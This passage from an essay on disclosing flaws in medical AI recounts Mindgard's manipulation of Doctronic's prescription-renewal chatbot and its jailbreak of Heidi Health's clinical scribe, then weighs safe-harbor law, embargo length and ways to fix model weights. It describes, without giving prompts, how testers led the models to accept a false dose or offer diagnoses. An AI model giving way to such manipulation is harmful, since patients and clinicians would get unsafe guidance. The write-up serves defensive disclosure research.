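Pavelle gave a fuller reply in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*. It amounts to the following argument:

- People can manipulate any language model into producing unsafe text. This is a known property of the technology and not a discovery about Doctronic.
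- Doctronic built the Utah system differently from the chatbot that Mindgard tested, and the Utah system would reject similar prompts.
- A chatbot's text cannot authorise a prescription, because other software controls which drugs and doses the service can renew.
- Mindgard's findings therefore show no real risk to patients in Utah.

Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, agrees that the weakness is common to language models and called the result more an indictment of the industry than of Doctronic. But if every language model has this weakness, the one that interviews patients in Utah presumably does too, so it is harder to believe that it would reject similar prompts. The safeguards that Pavelle listed are mostly outside the model. The software takes the drug from the patient's records, checks the dose against external databases and passes anomalies to a physician. The company's case depends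 on these safeguards, whether or not a user can manipulate the model.

Asked about the claim of a different system, Garraghan told MedCity News that Mindgard could neither confirm nor rule out a second version of the chatbot. The separate website supports Doctronic's account, as do the terms of service, which treat the renewal service separately from the public AI tool. Neither shows whether the two services share a model or standing instructions. Pavelle offered no test results that would show this, and Mindgard could not produce any without access.

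Pavelle's argument is stronger when he distinguishes text from prescriptions. Doctronic excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin from all its programs. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which oversees the pilot, also reports "hard stops" against unauthorised dispensing of these drugs. If the software works as described, Mindgard's most alarming example could not lead to a renewal in Utah.

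Renewing a permitted drug at the old dose can also be dangerous. The list of renewable drugs includes blood thinners, and Alan Smith, the physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, pointed out that these become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Pavelle said the system draws on the patient's medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the pharmacy data as a "fill record", which shows the medicines a patient has collected but not the clinical notes or recent laboratory results. The system may therefore have to learn about a new ulcer from the patient during the conversation. Even without an attacker, the model could fail to ask or could misread the answer. The drug would still be on the list and the dose would still match, so the other checks might pass.

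Pavelle also described the manipulation as confined to a single session. The chat was, but the stored summary carried the false dose into the same user's later chats. He was right that the test changed nothing for other users.

| Question | Public chatbot | Utah renewal service |
|---|---|---|
| Can a user make the model accept false medical guidance? | Yes, in Mindgard's test | Mindgard did not test it |
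| Can false guidance reach a physician? | It appeared in the summary prepared for one | Unknown |
| Can it produce a wrong prescription? | Mindgard did not try | Doctronic rules out new drugs, controlled drugs and changed doses, but a permitted drug may no longer be safe for the patient |

### The medical board's letter and the state's refusal

Smith told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend it. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) mentions Mindgard's findings alongside the letter, but the concern it quotes is about ordinary care. The members wrote that without contact with a physician, patients could "remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The consumer group Public Citizen later supported their request.

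The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explained that the pilot was still in Phase One, in which a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Officials considered it "already operating safely at the standard of care". In Phase Two, physicians would review renewals soon after the system issued them, and in Phase Three they would check a random sample. The officials also said they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and complained that the board should have acted through a public meeting.

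If the reviewers were careful, physician review probably kept patients reasonably safe in April. It will protect them much less in the later phases, when a patient may have the medicine before anyone checks. Review also works only if physicians can spot a manipulated case, and Mindgard had shown how false guidance could get into a document that a physician reads. The reviewers are Doctronic employees, and a Doctronic physician told MedCity News that they examine the outputs of every patient interaction, which should make such manipulation harder in Utah.

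The state tightened the pilot afterwards. On 6 May its AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and other drugs of its class. It also wanted the system to ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs before each renewal, and to send the case to a physician if any answer was yes. The office asked Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms stating that the company could not be liable for malpractice. *Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah slide deck for the medical board, reports that the state had removed one drug and started an independent evaluation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that several drugs were off the list.

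The pilot was still in Phase One seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. By then, the state and the board had set up a joint working group. Doctronic said in July that it expected to move to full automation soon, but in November its terms still described the Utah service as "physician-authorized", which suggests that physicians were still approving renewals.

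Fierce Healthcare also reports results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases, but counting either physician's approval can only raise the figure. The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these.

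The sample was small and the results come from ordinary requests, so they show little about how the service handles deliberate manipulation. After Mindgard's report, the state's AI office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". It had received no reports of serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months. Neither finding shows whether Mindgard's method would work on the Utah service.

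### Heidi Health and the staging system

Mindgard had more success with another medical company. Heidi Health sells an AI scribe, which writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Emergency departments across New Zealand use it, and more than 1,250 frontline clinicians there have access. The scribe's standing instructions forbid it to suggest diagnoses or treatments. Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* describes how the firm's testers removed that restriction on 3 February 2026 and got the scribe to assess an invented patient.

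When Mindgard asked on 19 February how to report this, Heidi first replied that it did not engage with unsolicited vulnerability disclosures. Mindgard answered that it would publish if the company offered no way to resolve the problem. Heidi's security team asked for the details later that day and again on 22 February, and Mindgard sent them on 23 February. The team replied the same day that the finding was relevant and that Heidi's new guardrails blocked the attack. It also gave Mindgard access to a staging system, a separate copy of the product used for testing. Mindgard confirmed on 1 March that the original problems were gone and published on 18 March, 27 days after first contact.

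Mindgard warned both Heidi and Doctronic that it would publish, so the warning alone does not explain why Heidi responded better. The most visible difference is that Heidi's security team answered Mindgard directly, while Doctronic's support desk closed the ticket. By providing a staging system, Heidi also gave the testers access and permission to test, so they could check the company's claim themselves instead of arguing about it in the press.

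A staging system may still differ from the deployed one. Mindgard's retest shows that the guardrails worked on Heidi's test copy, but it does not show when they reached the emergency departments in New Zealand. It is also unclear whether the original test, on an account Mindgard had created, matched the settings those hospitals use. Heidi could resolve most of this uncertainty by telling its customers which release contains the guardrails.

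Mindgard points out that a New Zealand expert group had reviewed the scribe for eight to ten months without catching the problem, and argues that such reviews should include attempts to break the system. Mindgard sells such testing, but the suggestion is sensible, because a national health service has far more power to demand access before it buys a product than an outside researcher has afterwards.

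### Safe harbor in 2025 and 2026

Heidi in effect gave its permission after the test, whereas a safe harbor gives permission in advance. A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, prosecution and account bans.

In the United States, the main criminal risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Since 2022 the Justice Department has instructed its prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing. It also covers only research into security flaws, so it might protect someone who jailbreaks a medical chatbot but not someone who investigates whether a risk score is too low for patients over eighty. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets, who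 work for the bug bounty company HackerOne, report that the company has urged the department to extend the protection to good-faith AI research.

Copyright law adds another risk because it forbids circumventing the technical measures that protect copyrighted works. HackerOne supported an exemption for AI research, but the US Copyright Office recommended against one in 2024. The Office concluded that the obstacles researchers had described came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from this part of copyright law.

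If the Copyright Office was right, the most useful protection is the vendor's permission. Cohen and Sherrets note that bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" in terms of service can deter researchers, and Doctronic's terms contain versions of both. CISA and its partners recommend that companies promise not to sue, but the promise protects only researchers who follow the company's disclosure policy. Few of the policies in Piao and colleagues' sample mention AI risks, so a company's promise may not cover researchers who test a model's behaviour.

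In January 2026, HackerOne published template wording to fill this gap, called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to refrain from legal action and to waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent. These commitments cover only systems that the company owns or controls. The software firm behind a hospital's symptom assistant could therefore agree not to take legal action against a finder, but it could not waive the terms of the lab that trained the base model or give permission on behalf of the hospital.

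State legislatures have done little to help. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews bills from seven states. Four of the bills, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, are now law. The bills require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. They don't make researchers liable for anything, but they also don't include a safe harbor for authorised security research that uses a frontier model, for example to look for weaknesses in a hospital's server. Disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection of researchers, infers that developers will make their models refuse more requests that look like hacking, including legitimate ones.

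Disclose.io accepts that the bills concern far greater harm than any authorised test could cause, but argues that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory cause such harm. Bills modelled on California's law set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io prefers Connecticut's wording, which defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond it, so that an authorised test is not an attack. Even with that wording, a developer may still refuse the researcher's request. A safe harbor in these bills would also do little for someone testing a small medical company, because New York's law, for instance, applies to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

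Evaluators who have a developer's agreement face different problems, such as too little access or pressure over what they publish. To address these, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. The standard is of little use to an uninvited finder like Mindgard, but hospitals and regulators could use it when they write contracts.

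A hospital could require its vendor to provide a test copy with invented patients, to identify the version and settings the hospital uses, and to let testers publish their results after an agreed time. Utah has similar leverage over Doctronic, which already has to send the state detailed monthly reports. As a condition of the pilot, the state could ask for a copy of the renewal service that is not connected to any pharmacy, and invite Mindgard or another firm to repeat the January test on it.

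## How long a flaw should be kept secret

In the Orthanc, Doctronic, Heidi Health and jailbreak cases, CERT/CC or Mindgard published the flaws within about seven weeks of first contacting a vendor. Such delays follow the customs of software security, where people have long argued about how long an embargo should last but mostly accept that some secrecy protects users. It is less clear that secrecy protects users when the flaw is in a model, because a hospital that has not heard about the flaw keeps relying on the model.

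### The argument for an embargo

The usual argument has four premises.

Premise 1: Attackers do not yet know about the flaw.

Premise 2: The vendor will release a fix before the embargo ends.

Premise 3: Until then, users could do little to protect themselves even if they knew.

Premise 4: A deadline makes the vendor work on the fix instead of ignoring the report.

Conclusion: Keeping the flaw secret until the fix or the deadline does less harm than publishing it at once.

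Orthanc fits this argument fairly well, but model flaws vary much more. Orthanc's developers had a patch ready within two weeks, and a hospital could hardly have rewritten the image decoder on its own.

### What attackers already know

Even with ordinary code, people who find a flaw can no longer assume that nobody else has found it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone check out of an online store for zero dollars, and was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions, but within hours others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it.

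Experimental results are more mixed. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten cheap AI models the source files that contained flaws other AI systems had discovered. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, and none found another 11. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), which also gave models the right file, the best of three models found two of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An attacker who does not know which file to search would have a harder time, although newer models would probably do better.

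Anyone can attack a public medical chatbot without its source code by typing messages until something works, so somebody has probably found a way to manipulate it before an honest researcher reports one. An X-ray classifier sold only to hospitals is better protected, because attackers have the same trouble getting access as researchers do. It hardly matters whether attackers know that a risk score runs too low for patients over eighty, because they have nothing to gain from the error.

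Publishing a flaw can do harm even if some attackers already know about it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare publishing AI research with disclosing software flaws, and warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers. They argue that publication makes the most difference to people who can apply knowledge but could not have discovered it. Copying a working jailbreak takes almost no skill, so publishing one would help many people who could not have written it.

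### Whether a fix will come in time

Software vendors often meet the deadline. *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. But outside maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws that finders reported to them in bulk. Anthropic, which uses its models to search open-source software for flaws, had reported 5,087 by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old, so that share should rise.

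Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps defenders only if they can find a solution and spread it easily. Software vendors can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Fixing a model flaw is usually slower and less certain, because changing the weights to correct one behaviour can disturb others.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The researcher knew of no simple, fully effective remedy except giving up master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. A hospital whose X-ray classifier can't recognise disease when someone adds a small mark to the image is more like the owner of such a building than someone waiting for a browser update.

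Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. This is a good reason to be careful with working attacks, but it does not support a temporary embargo. If defenders still have no fix when the embargo ends, they are no better prepared for publication than they were at the start.

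Their argument is also mainly about deliberate misuse. In an appendix they suggest extending it to unintended harm, with the example of a text generator that produces profanity, whose developers could delay publishing it until they had solved the problem. The delay prevents harm because nobody outside can use the generator until it is published. But a hospital is already using its risk score, so delaying news of a flaw in the score only prolongs the harm.

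### What users can do in the meantime

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu model a public body that chooses the length of the embargo and a vendor that then chooses when to release its patch. Left alone, the vendor typically releases the patch later than would be best for society, so the public body shortens the embargo to speed up the patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the best embargo is even shorter.

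Hospitals almost always have a workaround for a model flaw, because they treated patients before they bought the model. A ward can go back to hourly checks for everyone over eighty, and a bank can ask a loan officer to review refusals. These measures take up staff time, and a hospital that switches off a useful classifier may miss some disease that the classifier would have caught. Staff can weigh these drawbacks only if somebody tells them about the flaw.

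Google Project Zero (2019), a team that searches widely used software for flaws, by default does not share its reports with affected organisations before publication. It has seen early sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. This rule is reasonable for a phone or a browser, whose users mostly have to wait for the vendor. For a faulty risk score, the same rule would keep the warning from the nurses who could act on it.

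### Whether a deadline makes the vendor act

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors decide when to publish flaws. Vendors took over six months to fix many of them and never fixed others. Project Zero then adopted a 90-day deadline, and by July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws by the deadline.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The blog Shape of Code (2016) re-plotted the study's data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and questioned the popular belief that public disclosure speeds up fixes. The unadjusted curves do not settle the matter, because finders may publish different kinds of flaw from those they report privately. Arora and colleagues tried to account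 for such differences, so their estimate is probably the better guide, although the data are old and do not cover trained models.

A deadline puts less pressure on the vendor of a model than on the vendor of ordinary software. Piao and colleagues found that only 64% of the AI vendors in their sample had any channel for receiving reports. Doctronic did not answer Mindgard even after Mindgard warned that it would publish. The company given the deadline may also be unable to repair the model, for example if it is a software firm that built a hospital's assistant on another company's weights.

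Enforcing a disclosure deadline can also do more damage with a model flaw than with a software flaw, because a jailbreak prompt is often the whole attack. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed software flaw barely helps attackers, because its reports usually describe only one of several steps in an attack and the other steps take considerable skill.

Project Zero also publishes a flaw immediately if the vendor refuses to fix it, and from then on treats it as an ordinary bug. That would be a good rule for the risk score, because hospitals should hear about the dispute immediately if the vendor insists that the score works as intended. The rule would work poorly for a universal jailbreak, which is just as useful to attackers after the vendor has declared it out of scope.

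### A simple model of the harm

A rough calculation shows when secrecy is worth its cost. Measure harm as the number of patients injured per day across all the hospitals that use a product, and let

- b be the daily harm in ordinary use that a warning would prevent,
- m be the daily harm from attacks once attackers know about the flaw,
- q be the chance that they already know.

Each day of secrecy costs b + qm on average. Patients suffer the preventable harm, and they also suffer the attacks if attackers know already. Publication prevents the ordinary harm but tells every attacker, so it costs m a day. Secrecy is better when

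b + qm < m, or b < (1 − q)m

The right-hand side is the extra attack harm that publication would cause. The table applies this to two invented cases in which the vendor delivers a fix on day 60.

| | Chatbot that users can manipulate | Score that misses sick patients |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.1 | 3 |
| m | 2 | 0 |
| q | 0.3 | Makes no difference |
| Daily harm under secrecy | 0.1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.7 | 3 |
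| Daily harm after publication | 2 | 0 |
| Harm over 60 days of secrecy | 42 | 180 |
| Harm over 60 days after publication | 120 | 0 |

Keeping the flaw secret prevents 78 injuries in the chatbot case but causes 180 in the score case. No embargo on the score's flaw is worthwhile, however short, even if a fix is certain. A 30-day embargo would still lead to 90 injuries that a warning would have prevented.

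For the chatbot, secrecy remains better until q, the chance that attackers already know about the flaw, passes 95%, because m is so much larger than b. Real attacks may show a similar gap. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites earlier research in which attacks on a software flaw rose by up to several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. Frequent rediscovery is therefore a weaker argument for early publication than it first appears, at least when ordinary use does little harm.

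### Where the model is too simple

In the model, every hospital hears a public warning and acts on it. If half of them miss the warning, b is half as large. A badly worded warning could make b negative, for example if doctors stop trusting the score for patients it assesses correctly.

It also assumes that a warning does nothing to stop attackers. If hospitals could use the warning to block a share d of attacks, the harm from publication would be (1 − d)m a day, and secrecy would be better only when b < (1 − d − q)m. With the chatbot's figures, publication is better once hospitals can block more than 65% of attacks. A hospital that switches the chatbot off blocks all of them but also loses the chatbot's benefits.

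The fix arrives on day 60 in both columns, but if Arora and colleagues are right, the vendor would fix the flaw sooner after publication. If public pressure cut the time to 20 days, publication would lead to 2 × 20 = 40 injuries in the chatbot case, slightly fewer than the 42 under secrecy. The model also keeps q constant, but in practice q probably rises each week as more people test the chatbot, so the benefit of secrecy shrinks.

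Most importantly, the model assumes that there will be a fix. Suppose nobody can repair the chatbot and hospitals need 30 days after publication to replace it. Publishing today costs 2 × 30 = 60 injuries. Waiting 60 days and then publishing costs the 42 injuries of the embargo and the same 60 afterwards, or 102 in total. The embargo has only postponed the attacks and added to the harm. (A delay could still help if hospitals already planned to retire the chatbot soon, since attackers would have less time to use what they learned.)

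A finder could instead keep the method secret permanently, but this would lead to 0.7 injuries a day for as long as anyone uses the chatbot. After about 86 days, the total would exceed the 60 injuries from publishing immediately. Permanent secrecy would be reasonable only if the flaw's details could do exceptional damage, or if the finder could warn hospitals without revealing the method.

### The time limits in use

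The table compares some published limits. They generally set when a finder may publish, but do not require the vendor to have a fix by then.

| Finder | Flaws covered | Usual limit | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | Flaws it finds in software and hardware | 90 days, or up to 14 more if a fix is imminent | 7 days |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | Flaws it finds in other organisations' software | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 7 days |
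| OpenAI | Flaws it finds in other organisations' software | None fixed | It may publish |
| Transluce, security vulnerabilities | Flaws it finds in AI systems | 60 days, or longer by agreement | No separate limit |
| Transluce, behavioural flaws | Flaws it finds in AI systems | Case by case | Case by case |

The customary 90-day deadline comes from Google's Project Zero. If the vendor delivers a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the update. It has granted very few exceptions. The longest, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, and processors are about as hard to patch as a model's weights.

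Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced on 16 November that the company would cut its own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 or 45. It gives two reasons: other people's models increasingly find the same bugs, and models can now help write the fixes. The policy allows more time for flaws that vendors cannot fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

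These limits would not apply if a nurse found that an assistant built on Claude gives dangerous advice. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers vulnerabilities that Anthropic finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software it has permission to test. Anthropic has a separate policy for reports it receives from outsiders. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also covers only flaws in third-party software. A company can promise to publish other vendors' bugs after 30 days without committing to fix its own model in that time, or to let anyone publish a flaw in it.

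Anthropic has not always kept to its own limits either. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counts ten undisclosed findings past the 90-day mark. In its November announcement, the company acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers 30 more days. The extra time may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but a vendor has less reason to hurry if it expects an extension.

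People in software security disagree about whether shorter limits are wise. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a post for the software company Red Hat, argues that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. There is some evidence against shortening the limits. *SoK* found that the time between disclosure and attack had not shortened noticeably. Mosk studied large US firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview and found that they more than doubled their disclosures, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms. But Anthropic chose firms with unusually large resources, and a small medical software company might not keep up as well.

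Transluce's policy is the only one in the table written for flaws in AI systems. For a behavioural flaw, Transluce considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the provider is likely to make it within a reasonable period, and whether secrecy in the meantime helps or harms the public. Those factors largely overlap with the harm model, and they would give the right answer for the score that misses sick patients. But they put less pressure on a vendor than a fixed date would, because the vendor cannot predict the outcome. Transluce may also refuse advance notice to companies that have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, which adds some pressure.

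Other timelines can also constrain a finder, such as a journal's embargo on an accepted paper or the 30- and 60-day periods that the US Food and Drug Administration expects medical device makers to follow.

### Separate dates for the warning and the method

A finder can release a warning on one date and the method of attack on another, though all these calculations treat publication as a single act. Project Zero has tried a version of this since July 2025, publicly announcing within a week that it has reported a flaw but giving no technical details. Willis (2025), who introduced the trial, wanted to shorten the delay between a supplier having a fix and the companies that build on its product passing it to their users. Hospitals face the same delay when a corrected base model has to reach them through a chain of suppliers.

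With software, even a vague warning carries some risk. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for critical software flaws, in which the company wrote, "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability." The plan would give organisations early notice based on their protective role, the time they need to act and their ability to handle sensitive information. A hospital would have a good claim to early notice under the first two criteria.

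For many model flaws, the warning reveals much less. Attackers already know that chatbots can be manipulated, so they would learn almost nothing from a warning that tells hospitals to have a pharmacist check every dose the assistant suggests. In the invented chatbot case, an early warning like this would remove the ordinary harm and leave an expected 0.6 injuries a day from attacks, or fewer if the pharmacists catch some of them. That is better than full secrecy or full publication. The flaw in the score that misses sick patients involves no attack method to withhold, so its finder can publish everything on the first day.

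The X-ray classifier is a harder case. The most useful warning would describe the mark that makes the classifier label a diseased lung healthy, but an attacker would then know what to draw. The finder could instead advise radiologists to reread every image that the classifier labels healthy. This would protect patients without revealing the mark, but the radiologists would have far more work until the vendor had a fix.

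## What it takes to fix a flaw in a model's weights

Orthanc's developers fixed their image decoder by changing some arithmetic and adding a check. They could run the finders' file against the new version, see the server reject it, and be fairly sure that everything else worked as before. When a small mark can fool an X-ray classifier, the supplier has no faulty line of code to change. The supplier can either alter the weights, which may change how the classifier reads any scan, or leave them alone and change how the hospital uses the output.

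### Changing the weights

The most thorough remedy is to correct the training data and retrain the model. If the classifier learned to associate the mark with healthy lungs because of how one clinic stamped its images, the supplier could erase the stamps, or add stamped images of diseased lungs until the mark no longer predicts whether lungs are healthy. Some flaws also require changing what the model is trained to predict, because more data of the same kind would not fix them. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a population-health algorithm that used spending as a stand-in for medical need and so underestimated how ill Black patients were.

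Retraining may change any of the weights, so the supplier's old test results no longer apply. The supplier has to test the new version on scans that neither version has seen, including newly marked ones, and compare the results by hospital and patient group. Sometimes retraining is too expensive. *Securing AI*, a CSET policy brief (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), reports that OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3 but did not think it serious enough to justify spending an estimated $4.6 million on retraining.

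Training a classifier to resist deliberately altered images can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. In a competition that Lohn and Hoffman describe, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62% despite additional training on over a billion images, and it still misclassified altered images more than half the time. A hospital would be unlikely to accept a similar drop, or 17 more errors per hundred scans, for partial protection against an attack it may never face.

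Fine-tuning a model on questions it got wrong, paired with the right answers, is cheaper than retraining it from scratch. To correct a model's advice to double a missed dose of a blood thinner, a health-AI company might write several hundred questions about missed doses, with correct answers. The company then has to test the model on differently worded questions, because the model may have learned only the phrasing of the examples.

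Tests of a fix also have to cover unrelated subjects. Training on a narrow set of examples can weaken a model's existing abilities, and a model trained to be careful about missed doses may start refusing to discuss medicines at all. Suppliers can limit this by mixing in older examples. In the same way, a customer who later fine-tunes the model for another purpose can unintentionally weaken its safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

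Model editing is narrower still. An engineer looks for the weights that contribute most to one association and changes only those. The model may then answer the original question correctly but still follow the old rule elsewhere. It might state that nobody should take a double dose after missing one, yet schedule two tablets today for a patient who forgot yesterday's.

Unlearning, or training a model to stop producing certain material, can likewise suppress the material without removing it. Researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge by briefly fine-tuning a model on related but different material, so a good answer to the finder's original question is weak evidence of a repair. A stricter test is to fine-tune the model in the same way and see whether the old behaviour returns.

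### Leaving the weights alone

A hospital can change a classifier's threshold in minutes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have pneumonia, and the classifier catches 400 of them while raising 475 false alarms. After the hospital lowers the threshold, the classifier catches 450 but raises 1,140 false alarms, or about 13 extra false alarms for each extra case. The hospital can check the change by applying the new threshold to the stored scores of past patients with known diagnoses.

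The risk score runs too low for patients over eighty, but a lower threshold for them could compensate if the score still ranks them in roughly the right order. A bank has less freedom to set separate thresholds, because doing so for a legally protected group may be unlawful discrimination. No reasonable threshold will fix the X-ray classifier's errors if the mark turns a very high score into a very low one.

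A filter checks messages before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the patient. Heidi Health told Mindgard that its new guardrails blocked the attack on the same day Mindgard sent the details. Retraining and testing a clinical model would take far longer. The supplier has to test a filter on many variations of the attack and on ordinary messages. A filter that blocks only the phrase "missed dose" will let through "I forgot my pill", while a broad one may block a patient who urgently needs an answer.

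Lohn and Hoffman also suggest using independent sensors and collecting data in ways that make tampering harder. For the X-ray classifier, this could mean restricting who can alter an image between the scanner and the software.

The hospital can instead limit what the model's output can lead to, much as Doctronic lets other software control the drug and dose. More often, it asks a clinician to check the output, but clinicians do not reliably catch errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became less accurate, by 11.3 percentage points, when the AI advising them had a systematic bias. Showing the clinicians on an image what the AI had based its advice on did not significantly reduce this effect. In 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those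 recommendations appeared in the final documentation. A hospital that relies on human review should also test its reviewers, for example by planting known errors in a trial run and counting how many they catch.

The remaining options are to return to an earlier version or to switch the model off. An earlier version helps only if the supplier has kept it and it lacks the flaw. Switching the model off ends its harm but also any benefit. In the Kenyan clinics, reviewers judged that existing risks to patients were fully mitigated in 118 encounters and that recommendations were harmful in 115. A later randomised trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events related to the model. On those figures, withdrawing the model might have made little measurable difference.

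### A better version that misreads 200 patients

Suppose the old version of the X-ray model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 scans correctly, with one scan per patient. After the supplier retrains it, the new version corrects 300 of the old errors but makes 200 new ones.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,800 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 700 |

Accuracy rises by (300 − 200) / 10,000, or one percentage point, from 90% to 91%. The improvement is almost certainly real. If the two versions were equally good, the 500 scans that only one of them read correctly would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of √500 / 2, or about 11. The new version got 300 of them right, which is 50 more than expected, or over four standard deviations.

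Yet the new version misreads 200 patients' scans that the old one read correctly, and a supplier who announces only the rise to 91% doesn't disclose this. The figure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. If the 300 corrections were all false alarms and the 200 new errors are all missed pneumonias, the new version spares 300 healthy people a second look but misses 200 sick people whom the old one caught. The hospital's radiologists may also have learned where the old version tended to fail and checked those scans more carefully, but they have no such habit for the new errors.

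A test of ordinary size would probably not reveal any of this. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines the public summaries of 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. In 300 scans, the supplier would expect about nine corrections and six new errors, and chance could easily produce that difference.

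One real update was tested at exactly that size. IMVARIA's Fibresolve program helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, on CT scans. Its second version adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when that information is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study with company-affiliated authors, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the program correctly cleared, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%.

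The versions agreed on 96.7% of patients, so they differed on ten. The published percentages imply that the new version corrected eight errors and introduced two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The update also left a known weakness in place. Among patients with well-preserved lung capacity, both versions caught only 11.8% of those who had the disease.

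Hospitals could ask suppliers for the number of corrections and new errors, along with the overall accuracy. A hospital could also run the two versions side by side for a few weeks before switching. Its radiologists would need to study only the scans on which the versions disagree, about 500 in 10,000 in the invented example. This would show what the update changes for that hospital's own patients, though it would not reveal the 700 errors that both versions make.

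### Approval before an update

Regulated sectors slow updates partly to catch new errors like these. In the United States, medical device makers have traditionally needed a new regulatory submission for significant changes, even improvements. This suits models poorly, so the FDA now lets makers get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a device's maker submits a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and implement them, and their likely impact. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release any change the plan covers without another submission, as long as it follows the agreed methods.

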